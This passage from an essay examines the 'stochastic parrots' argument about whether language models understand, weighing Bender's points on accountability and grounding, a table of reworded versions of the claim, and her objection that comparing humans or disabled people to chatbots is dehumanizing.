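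Bender's 2026 lecture gives an example of what speakers do beyond exchanging words. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. Her companion says yes. When she concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, he replies that he didn't say that. He has committed himself to the claim that it is raining, but he can still refuse responsibility for the advice. A chatbot could produce the same replies. Whether anyone would be committed to them depends on who is responsible for the chatbot's words, which nobody can tell from the text.

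### Repairing the claim about parrots

A critic whose general claim has met a human exception can add a condition that humans don't satisfy. The reductio then fails or succeeds according to the condition:

| Claim | Do humans meet the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing words partly by chance rules out understanding | Yes | Humans refute it |
| Learning from statistical patterns rules out understanding | Yes, for part of what they learn | Humans refute it |
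| Learning by prediction and nothing else rules out understanding | Probably not | Humans are no counterexample |
| Learning from linguistic form alone rules out understanding | No | Humans are no counterexample |
| Only someone who can answer for her words really asserts anything | Yes, normally | Humans are no counterexample |

Evidence that a training objective doesn't determine the learned mechanism still counts against the claim that a system trained to predict does nothing else. If Alexander is right about the brain, humans are also a counterexample. But the comparison with humans barely addresses the objections about grounding and accountability, because people have bodies, encounter what they talk about, and are held responsible for what they say.

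Thomas Kahle, a mathematician in Magdeburg, quoted on social media a paper which suggests that some of our prized abilities may not be much more sophisticated than the algorithms that imitate them. The paper warns critics against a "god of the gaps" position, in which whatever machines can't yet do becomes the essence of being human. That warning is fair to anyone who adds a condition after each new success, but Bender and Koller stated the grounding condition in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it isn't a response to anything chatbots have done since.

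Where the reductio succeeds, it removes a reason for denying that language models understand, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Similarly, penguins disprove the claim that nothing with feathers can swim, but this doesn't show that sparrows can.

### The objection that the comparison dehumanizes people

Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, objects to the comparison on moral grounds. She uses "dehumanization" for the state of failing to see another person as fully human, for acts that express this or imply that someone isn't fully human, and for the experience of being seen or treated this way. By "fully human" she means having all human rights, having an inner life and point of view as much as anyone else, and being welcome as one's full self. She refuses to talk with people who won't accept her humanity as a starting point.

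Bender's objection applies to one reading of Altman's tweet. If the tweet means that people have no more inner life than a chatbot, it contradicts part of her definition of being fully human. But her starting point is also a premise of the reductio. Step 4 states that humans understand, and the argument fails without it. Someone can therefore put the reductio to Bender without doubting her humanity, though a person who has heard the question many times may not want to check which version is meant.

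Bender also discusses Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who wrote in 2021 about whether language models understand us. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts, and that language models might therefore form them too. Bender replies that he can't show that the models are like people, and that he therefore ends up saying that disabled people are like something that isn't human.

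The facts of Keller's life are reason enough to reject the analogy, whether or not it also insults anyone. She could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case is good evidence that a learner doesn't need every sense, but it doesn't support the idea that a learner could do without all of them.

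A comparison can be demeaning and still be accurate. Many Victorians found it degrading to be related to apes, but Darwin was right that they were. Bender's objection counts against the accuracy of comparing humans to stochastic parrots only where she identifies something the comparison omits, such as intentions or relationships. Her moral objection concerns how the comparison is used. A company that sells chatbots gains if customers think a teacher or a nurse is only another source of plausible sentences. An employer who believes this may replace the nurse with a chatbot and lose the person who would have noticed that a patient had stopped eating.

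Gilestro uses the moral argument against the critics. Phillis Wheatley published a book of poems in 1773, while she was enslaved in Boston, and Thomas Jefferson later denied that she was a poet. Gilestro presents this as an early case of dismissing someone's work as mere imitation, and thinks critics of language models are doing the same. The history is a good reason to distrust the charge of "mere mimicry" when nobody says what would count as the real thing. But Jefferson had ample evidence that Wheatley was a person with thoughts of her own, and he discounted it because she was black. Nobody has comparable evidence about a language model, and Bender would presumably object to this analogy for the same reason she objects to the one with Keller.
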